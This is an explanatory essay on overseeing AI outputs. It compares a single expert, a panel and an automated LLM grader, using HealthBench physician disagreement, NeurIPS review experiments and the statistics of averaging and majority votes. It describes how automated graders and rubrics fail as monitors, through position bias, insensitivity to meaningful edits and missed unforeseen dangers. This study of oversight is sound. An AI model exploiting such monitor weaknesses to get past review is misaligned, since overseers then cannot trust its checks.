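# Choosing between a top expert, a panel and an automated grader for overseeing AI

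## The three options and the kinds of error they make

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it does or produces so that people find its faults and act on them. Some checks are mechanical, such as whether a program compiles. But much of the checking calls for judgment, and the organiser must then decide whose judgment to rely on. One option is a single expert chosen for outstanding skill. Another is a panel of several human or machine judges whose separate verdicts the organiser combines into one. The third is an automated grader, a language model or trained classifier that scores outputs. Research papers often call it an "LLM judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

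A hospital group might have 1,000 chatbot answers to patients' medical questions and want to know which contain dangerous advice. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) asked four public chatbots 222 questions of the sort people type into a search engine, and physicians assessed the 888 answers. An answer counted as unsafe if it could harm a patient who acted on it. One example was advice to take salty broth during an illness, which could injure a week-old baby. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for the best chatbot to 13% for the two worst. Those chatbots date from late 2024 and newer ones may well do better, but at these rates about 50 to 130 of the hospital group's answers would be dangerous.

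The hospital could give all the answers to its best physician. Reading them would take 50 hours at three minutes each, and the result would reflect one person's knowledge and blind spots. Draelos and colleagues split the work among fifteen physicians, but only had the capacity for one of them to read the answers to any given question, so the data don't show how a second physician would have judged the same answer.

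A panel would supply that second opinion, at two or more times the cost. HealthBench, a medical test for language models published by OpenAI, gives a real but rather thin example. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed HealthBench data in which 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases. Each case consists of a conversation, a model's response and one criterion from a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an output. The median case had two physicians, enough to reveal a disagreement but too few to settle it by majority.

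HealthBench also uses the automated option. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks each criterion as met or not met for each response. A hospital that adopted this method could grade all 1,000 of its answers cheaply with the same rubric. The grader agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but how reassuring that is depends on how good the physicians' verdicts were.

### Grading an answer and searching for a flaw

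So far the hospital's job has been a grading task, in which the overseer judges an output it is given and the possible error is a wrong verdict. Suppose the hospital instead wants to find the worst thing the chatbot might ever tell a patient. Somebody then has to think of the question that draws out the bad answer. This is a search task, in which the overseer must find flaws without knowing how many there are or where they are. The standard example is red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave to find its weaknesses. An expert who never thinks of the right question gives no wrong verdict, but the flaw remains and no record shows that anyone missed it.

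Draelos and colleagues describe their study as red teaming, but their physicians mostly graded answers rather than searched for failures, because the researchers had fixed the questions beforehand. The physicians could search only within each answer, where they were free to object to anything. Draelos and colleagues criticise HealthBench for lacking this freedom. It penalises an unsafe statement only if a physician had already listed it as an unsafe reply to that question, whereas there are "essentially limitless ways to give bad medical advice". A rubric turns a search task into a grading task, so any danger its writers failed to foresee goes unpenalised.

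The two tasks also call for different ways of combining people's work. If five testers each have an independent 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The chance that a majority finds it is only about 6%. Majority voting makes sense for judging a given answer, but requiring a majority to find each flaw would discard most discoveries. This is unnecessary, because a tester who has found a flaw can usually show it to the others.

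### Bias and noise

Grading errors come in two forms, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call bias and noise in *Noise*, a book about professional judgment. Bias is error that repeats in the same direction across cases. Noise is unwanted variation between verdicts that should be the same, as when two doctors give identical patients different diagnoses. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by the same three writers, illustrates the distinction with a shooting range. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, while a noisy team's shots scatter. Someone looking at the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, can see the scatter but not the offset. Similarly, an overseer can measure noise without knowing any right answers, but needs them to measure bias.

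Where right answers exist, the direction of a grader's errors is a quick test of whether they are systematic. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that an automated grader named Jev Choice scored essays by school pupils learning English, and 99.5% of its errors were below the scores that trained human raters had given. The paper rightly rules out noise in the human scores as the explanation, because noise would have pushed errors both ways.

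Kahneman and colleagues then divide noise by its source. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher overall than others. When verdicts are yes or no, it takes the form of different thresholds. *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2021) explains that experts differ in how much evidence they require before they call a scan cancerous or a statement a lie, and that this is separate from how well they can tell the two classes of case apart. Stable pattern noise arises because judges differ consistently in how they react to particular cases. For example, a physician who once missed a heart condition in a farmer may refer every later farmer with chest pain for tests. Occasion noise arises because the same judge may judge the same case differently on another day. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*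 (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which surgeons gave opinions on the same cases at different times. On eight of the 19 test cases, between 20% and 29% of the responses changed. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) applies these three categories to a panel of four language models and finds a counterpart for each.

These parts add up, provided one squares them first:

mean squared error = bias² + level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

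In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman calls the equation behind this sum "completely trivial" but also extremely important. It is important because it gives bias and noise equal weight, so a given amount of either reduces accuracy equally.

Suppose three physicians score three chatbot answers for danger, from 0 (harmless) to 10 (potentially fatal). Each physician scores every answer twice, some weeks apart. Suppose also that the true scores are known.

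| Answer about | True danger | Physician A | Physician B | Physician C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever in an infant | 7 | 6, 8 | 8, 6 | 3, 5 |
| Giving up alcohol | 6 | 7, 5 | 2, 4 | 7, 5 |
| Sleeping pills | 5 | 9, 7 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |

*Bias.* The eighteen scores average 5 and the true scores average 6. As a group the physicians understate the danger by 1 point, so bias² is 1.

*Level noise.* Physician A's scores average 7, and those of B and C average 4. The group average is 5, so the deviations are +2, −1 and −1. Their squares are 4, 1 and 1, which average 2.

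*Stable pattern noise.* Physician B usually scores 1 point below the group. The group's average for the answer on the infant's fever is 6, so we would expect B to give it a 5, but B's two scores average 7, perhaps because B is a paediatrician. C's average for the answer on alcohol and A's for the one on sleeping pills are also 2 points higher than expected. The other six pairings of physician and answer are each 1 point lower than expected. The squares of these nine differences, three 4s and six 1s, average 2.

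*Occasion noise.* Each physician's two scores for an answer lie 1 point either side of their own average. The squares are all 1.

The total is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is also the average of the eighteen squared errors. The group's error is the same on all three answers here. If it varied, bias² would be the average of the group's squared error on each answer. Averaging the physicians' scores would shrink the three noise terms but not the shared bias. If one fixed judge, human or automated, did all the scoring, that judge's habits would become the bias of the whole process.

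The formula uses squared error, so it treats a score 2 points too high and a score 2 points too low as equally bad. This is an important limitation for oversight. In the hospital's case, missing a danger is clearly worse than raising a false alarm, because a patient may die, while a false alarm only means a second reading.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried this sort of decomposition on the real HealthBench verdicts. Which physician did the grading explained only 2.4% of the variation between "met" and "not met", which they equate with level noise. Which criterion was being graded explained 15.8%. They assign the remaining 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise together, since the two can't be separated when no physician graded the same case twice. That share seems too high for noise, because their model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between good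 and bad responses. Their own figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians grading the same case disagreed about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no verdicts the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. By this estimate, noise makes up around 60% of the variation instead of more than 80%. That is still much larger than the part due to harsh and lenient graders. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of the seven most extreme physicians, overall disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

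### Measuring agreement

Most studies report inter-rater agreement instead of breaking down error in this way. Inter-rater agreement is how often separate judges give the same verdict on the same item, or how close their verdicts are. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two judges agree, but it is easy to misread when one verdict is rare.

Suppose two physicians each read the hospital's 1,000 answers and flag 60 as dangerous, but only 10 answers are flagged by both. Each physician has flagged 50 answers that the other passed, and both have passed 890, so they agree on 900 of the 1,000, or 90%. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a colleague who passed all 1,000 answers without reading them would agree with either physician 94% of the time.

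Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two judges achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two judges who each flag 6% of answers at random will agree on 0.94² + 0.06², or 88.7%, of them. Kappa here is therefore (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. If the two physicians had each flagged half the answers and still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been 0.80.

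*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows this effect in data from examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%). Nearly all their verdicts were in the same category, and kappa was only 0.18. Rebalancing the verdicts by hand, with agreement still at 88%, raises kappa to 0.77. Statisticians sometimes call this a paradox, and a low kappa can make competent judges look poor when almost every item is easy. For the hospital, however, the low kappa is the useful figure, because both physicians thought an answer dangerous in only 10 of the 110 cases where at least one did.

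Kappa also depends on the material being judged. The four language models in *Not Self-Decidable* had kappas of 0.92 to 0.99 where the answer was clear and 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text.

Two other measures are common. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it accepts any number of raters and can penalize small disagreements less than large ones. The intraclass correlation is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from one named source. That source is usually the items being scored, and a high value is then desirable. In the table of three physicians above, the answers account for only about 12% of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas also compute the correlation for the physicians, where a low value is better.

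### Reliability and validity

All of these measures concern reliability, which means getting the same verdict again, from another judge or from the same judge later. Validity means getting the right verdict. Low reliability means that some verdicts are wrong, but judges can also agree on wrong verdicts. Kurvers and colleagues show that, in the simplest case, two independent judges who are each correct with probability *a* will disagree on a fraction 2*a*(1 − *a*) of yes-or-no cases. This comes to 18% whether the judges are right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time.

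In the example of the three physicians, an organiser who didn't know the true scores might make the verdicts less accurate by asking A to score lower, because A averages 7 and both colleagues average 4. If A then scored everything 3 points lower, level noise would vanish and the verdicts would look more consistent. But A had been the closest to the truth on average, so the group's bias would grow from 1 point to 2, and mean squared error would rise from 6 to 7.

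An automated grader can be extremely consistent and still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had models judge which of two answers was better. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for giving the same verdict on a repeat run. Yet it chose the answer in one of the two positions on the page in roughly 69% of comparisons, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set two requirements for a valid judge: its verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality of an answer, and should change when a small edit does. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first requirement scored 0.319 on the second.

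Testing validity requires a reference answer, the verdict that counts as correct when judges are scored. Sometimes it is a verified fact, such as whether a proof holds or whether a drug is known to damage a foetus. Often, though, it is only the majority opinion of some raters, and then a judge who sees a danger that the majority overlooked is marked wrong for it.

The choice of reference can change which judge looks best. Among the 21 models that Norman and colleagues compared, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th against human preferences, measured on MT-Bench, and 20th against objectively correct labels. The reference alone does not explain the drop, because the two tests used different questions and the models scored so closely on MT-Bench that their ranks meant little. Still, human preferences do reflect things unrelated to correctness. Chen and colleagues could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes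 in MT-Bench using only the surface form of the answers.

A majority opinion is also an unreliable standard when the people hardly agree. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three annotators and three language models score legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with each other far more than the humans did (alpha 0.41 against 0.09), yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score. The paper concludes that the models shared a pattern of their own. That is plausible, but an average of three people who agree so little is mostly noise, and even a perfect judge would have had trouble matching it.

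Some items may have no single right verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes the set of verdicts a rater would accept as reasonable from the one verdict the rater must pick on the form. A physician who could defend either "acceptable" or "problematic" for a borderline answer must still tick one box. If that choice becomes the reference answer, a second judge who ticks the other box is counted as wrong.

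## How much human experts disagree when they grade

Pairs of HealthBench physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, even though each criterion was written down and the only possible verdicts were "met" and "not met". About 77% of verdicts were "met", so chance alone would have produced 65% agreement, and kappa is just under 0.4.

Medical studies often report agreement as macro F1 instead. The F1 score for a verdict is twice the number of items to which both graders gave that verdict, divided by the sum of the two graders' totals for it. Macro F1 is the average of the scores for the two verdicts. The hospital physicians who each flagged 60 of 1,000 answers, with 10 in common, would score 20/120, or 0.17, for "dangerous" and 0.95 for "safe", giving a macro F1 of 0.56. Two graders who flagged the same share of answers at random would score about 0.5. Borgohain and Mariathas report that macro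 F1 between HealthBench physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

### Where the HealthBench disagreement lies

Borgohain and Mariathas coded each verdict as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", then fitted a linear mixed model:

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

A physician's leniency is how much more often that physician passes responses than colleagues do, after allowing for the criteria each of them graded. Some of the 34 criteria are easier to meet than others. The model's estimated variances were 0.0043 for physicians, 0.0286 for criteria and 0.1477 for the remainder, which give the shares of 2.4%, 15.8% and 81.8% already mentioned. A typical physician's pass rate was therefore only about 7 percentage points from the average.

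The remaining variation also includes real differences in quality, so Borgohain and Mariathas separately modelled whether the physicians on each case disagreed. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the measure. Knowing the criterion therefore hardly helps to predict whether physicians will disagree about a response, although it does help to predict whether the response will pass.

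Few other features predicted whether physicians would disagree. A model that used the length of the response and the wording of the criterion would pick the disputed case from a pair of one disputed and one undisputed case 58% of the time. A model that used numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance. Physicians agreed most on clearly good or clearly bad responses and disagreed more on middling ones, but part of this pattern is automatic because their own verdicts were the measure of quality. These features would give an organiser little help in choosing which cases should get a second reading.

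Medical specialty made little difference either. A language model sorted the conversations into 26 specialties, and among the large ones disagreement ranged only from 21% in family medicine to 24% in emergency medicine. None of the 300 pairs of specialties differed significantly. Physicians also did not disagree less when they graded within their own specialty. This last result is weak, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, and on average only 42% of those cases fell within the inferred specialty. Using specialists could still improve the verdicts without reducing disagreement, because a cardiologist who spots an error that a generalist overlooks will disagree with the generalist.

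### Would a better physician help?

The 2.4% of variation attributed to the physician reflects differences in leniency, not accuracy, so choosing a better physician could still reduce errors substantially. Suppose that 77% of responses truly meet their criterion. Physician A wrongly passes 2.5% of all cases and wrongly fails another 2.5%. For physician B, both figures are 12.5%. Each physician passes exactly 77% of cases, so the model would show no difference between them, even though B makes five times as many errors. The HealthBench figure supports only the conclusion that replacing harsh or lenient physicians with average ones would remove little of the disagreement.

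The overall disagreement rate isn't enough to determine whether some physicians are much more accurate than others either. If physicians err independently, they will disagree about 22% of the time whether all of them are wrong on 12.5% of cases or half are wrong on 2% and the other half on 23%, because only the average error rate affects overall disagreement. In the second case, an organiser could cut the average error rate from 12.5% to 2% by finding the more accurate half.

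Comparing how often individual physicians disagree with their colleagues could distinguish these situations. In the second, good physicians would disagree with their colleagues on about 14% of cases and poor ones on about 30%. Borgohain and Mariathas don't make this comparison in any of their nine analyses. The comparison would also be misleading if most physicians shared a misconception, so the organiser would still need some cases with verified answers.

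Choosing the best physician also can't remove occasion noise, which affects even that physician. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline category, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of the HealthBench remainder, but without repeat gradings this is a guess.

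### Similar checks in Japan and China

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medicine. Two physicians independently judged one chatbot response to each consultation. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 items both had judged, with a kappa of 0.51. Raw agreement was slightly lower than in HealthBench, but kappa was higher because chance explains less of the agreement. The two Japanese figures imply that chance agreement was about 50%, so "met" and "not met" must have been almost equally common. The physicians were also proposing changes to the rubric in the same session, so this wasn't a clean test of how well people apply a finished rubric.

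In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how two groups of physicians graded 11 language models' responses to 250 Chinese cases, using 30 yes-or-no criteria per case. The first group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, who are still training in their specialty. The second had 45 more senior physicians. Across 82,500 pairs of verdicts, agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across the models. The groups judged similar shares of criteria to be met, 51% and 54%, so a difference in overall severity can't explain much of the disagreement.

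In one case, a patient with long-standing diabetes reported chest tightness and near-fainting. Macro F1 was 0.921 on one model's response but 0.253 on Claude Opus 4.6's, which means the groups disagreed on at least about two-thirds of the criteria for Claude's response. Many of the disputed criteria called for specific instructions, such as when to seek emergency care. Claude had given broader advice, and the groups differed over whether implied advice was enough. They may well have agreed about the medicine but not about what counts as meeting a criterion.

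### What a precise rubric changes

Such disputes should become rarer when the rubric's writer spells out what counts. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, with an average of 71 criteria each. The criteria directly state the expected value, the permitted tolerance or the required feature. In one sample task, an AI agent must rank council buildings for rooftop solar panels, using maps, elevation data and a property register. Three experts graded one piece of AI work for each of 50 tasks, and any two of them agreed on 99.8% of the verdicts. An automated grader agreed with them on 96.2%.

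Singh and colleagues used only the criteria with higher weights in this check, and they warn that the result may not hold for minor formatting requirements. They also dropped some redundant criteria that the work had passed, which if anything made agreement harder. The automated grader erred towards leniency, passing 7.1% of the criteria that most of the experts had failed and failing 2.1% of those that most had passed. For an overseer looking for faults, the rate of wrongly passed criteria matters more than the overall agreement.

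Medicine is an intermediate case. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) broke the expected answers into narrow criteria and linked every medical claim to a passage in a source text. Three physicians who hadn't helped to write the rubrics gave 1,296 verdicts each, and their average macro F1 was 0.904. This isn't directly comparable with the HealthBench range, because each physician was scored against the other two, with a fourth settling ties, and that reference is steadier than one colleague's opinion. Even with these criteria, agreement depended on the question. Macro F1 was 0.962 for whether the model had calculated correctly, but 0.801 for whether it had applied the evidence properly to the patient, where kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69.

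These results are compatible with HealthBench, where the choice of criterion explained little of the disagreement, because most HealthBench criteria are of one broad kind. Three language models, by majority vote, classed about 70% of them as normative, meaning that they call for a value judgement. Comparing such criteria with one another can't show what would happen if exact ones replaced them. The rubric isn't the only reason for MKA's 99.8%, though, because checking whether a spreadsheet contains the right total is easier than judging whether medical advice is safe, however carefully the criterion is worded.

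A precise rubric also moves much of the expert judgement from grading to writing the criteria. For each MKA task, one expert spent three to eight hours assembling the files, solving the task and writing the criteria, and a second expert reviewed the result. The near-perfect agreement shows that people can apply these rubrics in the same way, but not that another expert would have written the same ones. Hisada and colleagues found conflicting opinions within the original HealthBench rubrics. One rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication, because the several physicians who wrote it had not reconciled their criteria.

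A precise criterion can also be wrong. One HealthBench conversation about chest pain was originally in Brazilian Portuguese. After machine translation into Japanese, its rubric still required the Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 responses met that criterion. When Hisada and colleagues changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the same 54 responses met it. Careful graders would probably have agreed with each other under either version.

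Other dangers are missing from the rubric. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers inserted known medical errors into chatbot responses, including responses to 500 HealthBench questions. Rubric grading missed some clinically important errors, particularly those that a rubric's writer couldn't have anticipated. Adding criteria aimed at such errors caught some of them but also flagged the original responses, so the improvement is hard to interpret. Physicians can show perfect agreement on an error that no criterion covers simply because the form has nowhere to record it.

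### Two committees, the same papers

HealthBench seldom had more than two physicians per case, so it can't show whether a larger group would give a stable verdict. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of their submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second, which was larger. For each submission, a committee normally had at least three reviewers and a chair, who weighed their reviews and the authors' reply.

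| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two full sets of reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees split | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Splits expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Kappa is about a third in both years, even though each verdict came from a group. The figure of about a half for accepted papers is uncertain for 2014, because the committees accepted only 43 and 44 papers, but the larger 2021 experiment confirms it. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses nine years of reviews from ICLR, another machine learning conference, to simulate the same test. Its simulation for 2021, with three reviewers per paper, matches the split rate that NeurIPS observed that year.

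Agreement was worst where the committees had to pick out a few papers. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, with only three in common. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other's flagged 22, again with only three in common. The ethics result is more troubling for AI oversight, which often means finding rare problems in a large volume of acceptable work.

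Cortes and Lawrence also split the variation in the 2014 scores into parts, using a model with a term for the item being graded, which the HealthBench model lacks. On a ten-point scale, the variance was 1.28 for the quality that a paper's reviewers agreed on, 0.24 (9% of the total) for how harsh each reviewer was in general, and 1.27 (46%) for a reviewer's opinion of a particular paper. This fits the HealthBench finding that experts differ far more over individual cases than in how harshly they grade overall. In simulations with these variances, committees of three independent reviewers had about 63% of their accepted papers in common. The real figure was about 50%, though chance could explain the gap. Adding reviewers made the simulated committees more consistent, but each extra reviewer helped less.

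Seven years later, they checked the scores against citations. The correlation was weak among rejected papers (0.22) and not significant among accepted papers (0.05). Citations are a poor measure of quality, and nearly all the accepted papers had high scores, so a real relationship between their scores and their quality would be hard to detect. Still, the result gives no reason to think that the reviewers could rank good papers correctly.

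### Error, or more than one defensible verdict

An organiser could treat this disagreement as error to be reduced. If every criterion has one right answer, one physician in each split pair must be wrong. With 22% of pairs split, the average physician must be wrong at least 11% of the time, and more often if pairs sometimes agree on a wrong answer.

Disagreement between graders can also be read as information. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research on data labelling in which disagreement can reveal ambiguous material, vague instructions or real differences between the labellers. An organiser who records only a single "correct" label loses the warning that the case was a close call.

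The NeurIPS experiment of 2021 provides evidence that experts disagree both because their standards differ and because they make mistakes. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers on which the two committees had split. In 48% of the responses, the chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee had been right. People are reluctant to admit mistakes, so the 7% probably understates the errors. Some chairs described real differences over how valuable a contribution was. Others reported that one committee had missed a serious problem that the other had found, such as an incorrect proof, and missing such a problem is an error whatever the committee's standards.

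HealthBench allows a more direct test of whether disagreement mostly reflects open medical questions, because physicians had separately labelled some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The disagreement rate was 13.4% in conversations where medicine has no settled answer, 13.2% in those with no uncertainty, and 28.0% in those where the user had left out information or phrased the question ambiguously. Perhaps physicians can easily agree on whether a response admits that a question is open, but fill in missing facts differently. The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but they suggest that fuller case descriptions would increase agreement more than avoiding open medical questions would.

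Cortes and Lawrence also argue for tolerating some inconsistency, because reviewers will make errors and it is better for those errors to vary than to shut out the same type of paper every time. Similarly, in AI oversight, one grader might always pass a dangerous type of answer that varied graders would sometimes catch. Varied graders help only if someone follows up when they disagree. At NeurIPS in 2021, the organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. That exception led them to reject four papers that one committee had accepted.

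## Following the best judge or averaging several: the arithmetic

When graders disagree as often as these physicians and reviewers did, averaging their verdicts should cancel some of their errors. But an organiser who knows an outstanding expert might do better to follow that person alone. On a grading task, the right choice depends mostly on how much more accurate the expert is and how much the other judges' mistakes overlap.

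### Averaging scores

Suppose k physicians each score the danger of a chatbot's answers, and the organiser averages their scores. Each physician's errors have the same variance, σ², which is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean and so leaves out any constant bias. The error correlation, ρ, measures how much the physicians tend to err on the same answers. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

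Each error then has a part that all the physicians share, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². An ambiguous answer might mislead everyone, for instance, while one physician's tiredness affects only that physician's scores. Averaging leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the private part by k:

variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k = σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

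With five physicians whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the panel's average is (1 + 4 × 0.3)/5, or 0.44, of one physician's variance. A single expert with the same bias as the panel must have a variance below that to be more accurate. Typical error size is the square root of the variance, so the expert's errors must be about a third smaller than one physician's. They would have to be 55% smaller if the physicians' errors were uncorrelated, but only about 8% smaller if the correlation were 0.8.

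The same formula gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

effective number of votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | Variance of a five-judge average (one judge = 1) | Effective votes, 5 judges | Effective votes, 20 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
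| 0 | 0.20 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 2.27 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the first five judges are worth 2.3 independent judges, and the next fifteen together add only 0.7. An organiser with such a panel would gain more by finding judges who make different mistakes than by adding more of the same kind. This matters greatly for panels of language models. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) generalise the comparison to judges who may differ in bias, variance and correlation. They conclude that the ideal panel's errors are negatively correlated, so that one judge tends to be too high when another is too low. Five judges with a correlation of −0.1 would be worth about eight independent ones.

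Averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share, so an expert without that bias has an advantage. Suppose every physician understates the danger by 1 point on average and has an error variance of 4. One physician's mean squared error is then 1 + 4 = 5. Averaging five physicians whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 lowers it to 1 + 0.44 × 4 = 2.76, and averaging an unlimited number would lower it only to 2.2. An unbiased expert could therefore beat the panel of five with a variance of up to 2.76, which is 69% of an ordinary member's. If the panel had no shared bias, the limit would be 44%.

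### Adding colleagues to the expert

The organiser can also average the expert's judgments with those of some of the others. If the expert's errors have variance a, a colleague's have variance b, and their errors are unbiased and unrelated, the average of the two has variance (a + b)/4. This is less than a whenever b is less than 3a, so even a colleague with twice the expert's error variance can improve the result. If the errors are positively correlated, the limit falls from 3 times the expert's variance to about 2.1 times at a correlation of 0.3, and to 1.2 times at 0.8.

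Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, asked 201 adults about an imaginary committee that predicts attendance at film screenings. Its five members had average errors of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 people, and the participants chose whose forecasts to average. The best choice depends on how correlated the members' errors are, which the question didn't mention. The table shows the expected error for three possible correlations, assuming unbiased, normally distributed errors.

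| Forecasts averaged | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best member only | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Top two | 16.0 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Top three | 14.6 | 18.4 | 23.3 |
| Top four | 14.0 | 19.1 | 25.4 |
| All five | 13.8 | 20.1 | 27.5 |

Averaging everyone works best if the judges' errors are unrelated, and following the best member works best if the errors are mostly shared. At the middle correlation, averaging the top two or three beats both. Mannes and colleagues call a small panel of the judges with the best past records a small crowd, or in later work a select crowd. Most participants chose such a panel, with 82 picking the top two members and 59 the top three. Another 44 relied on a single member, and only 11 averaged all five.

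People often underrate averaging. Mannes and colleagues described another committee, whose members missed by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people, to a different group of 96 adults. Of these, 67 expected the average of all five forecasts to miss by 30, as much as the average member. That would be true only if the members always erred in the same direction. If their errors were unrelated, the average would miss by about 15. The best member would still beat the average here, because the second-best has four times the error variance.

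### Majority votes

For yes-or-no verdicts, such as "safe" or "dangerous", the organiser can take a majority vote. The classic result is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions. Each judge has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, a majority of an odd number of judges becomes more likely to be right as the number grows, and its probability of being right approaches certainty.

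Suppose five such judges are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which three or which four judges are right. The majority vote of five judges is right about 84% of the time, compared with 78% for three judges and 90% for nine. An outside expert must be right more than about 84% of the time to beat the panel of five.

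The comparison changes if the expert is one of the five and the other four are each right 70% of the time. If the expert is right 85% of the time, the majority is right 88% of the time, so the expert should accept being outvoted. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 89% of the time. But the organiser could follow the expert except when all four colleagues disagree with the expert, which would be right 92% of the time. Only an expert who is right more than about 97% of the time should overrule four independent colleagues who all agree.

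Katsikopoulos and King (2010), in *Swarm Intelligence in Animal Groups*, cite a proof that majority voting is best when the judges' accuracies are similar enough ("flat"), and following the expert is best when they are sufficiently "skewed". They also simulated groups of 3 to 15 animals choosing between two options. Following the expert was better when the animals' average accuracy was 10% or 50%, and the two methods did equally well when it was 90%. Their basic model gives the expert a large advantage, because accuracies vary widely within each group and every animal knows which one is the expert. When the simulated groups had to learn from past results which method to use, majority voting nearly always prevailed.

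The kind of evidence in a case can make judges' accuracies similar or very unequal. In *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer (2012) simulated agents that chose between two options by checking clues one at a time. When some clues were far more informative than others, five agents with partial knowledge of which clues mattered couldn't beat one agent who knew exactly. When the clues were about equally informative, a group that checked them in random order beat agents who all followed the best order, as long as the group had at least five members. By analogy, one specialist may be the better choice when a chatbot's advice depends on a single drug interaction that few physicians know about, and a panel may be better when there are many weak signs on both sides.

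### When most judges are wrong

Condorcet's theorem also implies that when independent judges are each right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority verdict less accurate. If five judges are each right only 40% of the time on some type of answer, the majority is right 32% of the time, and with nine judges this falls to 27%.

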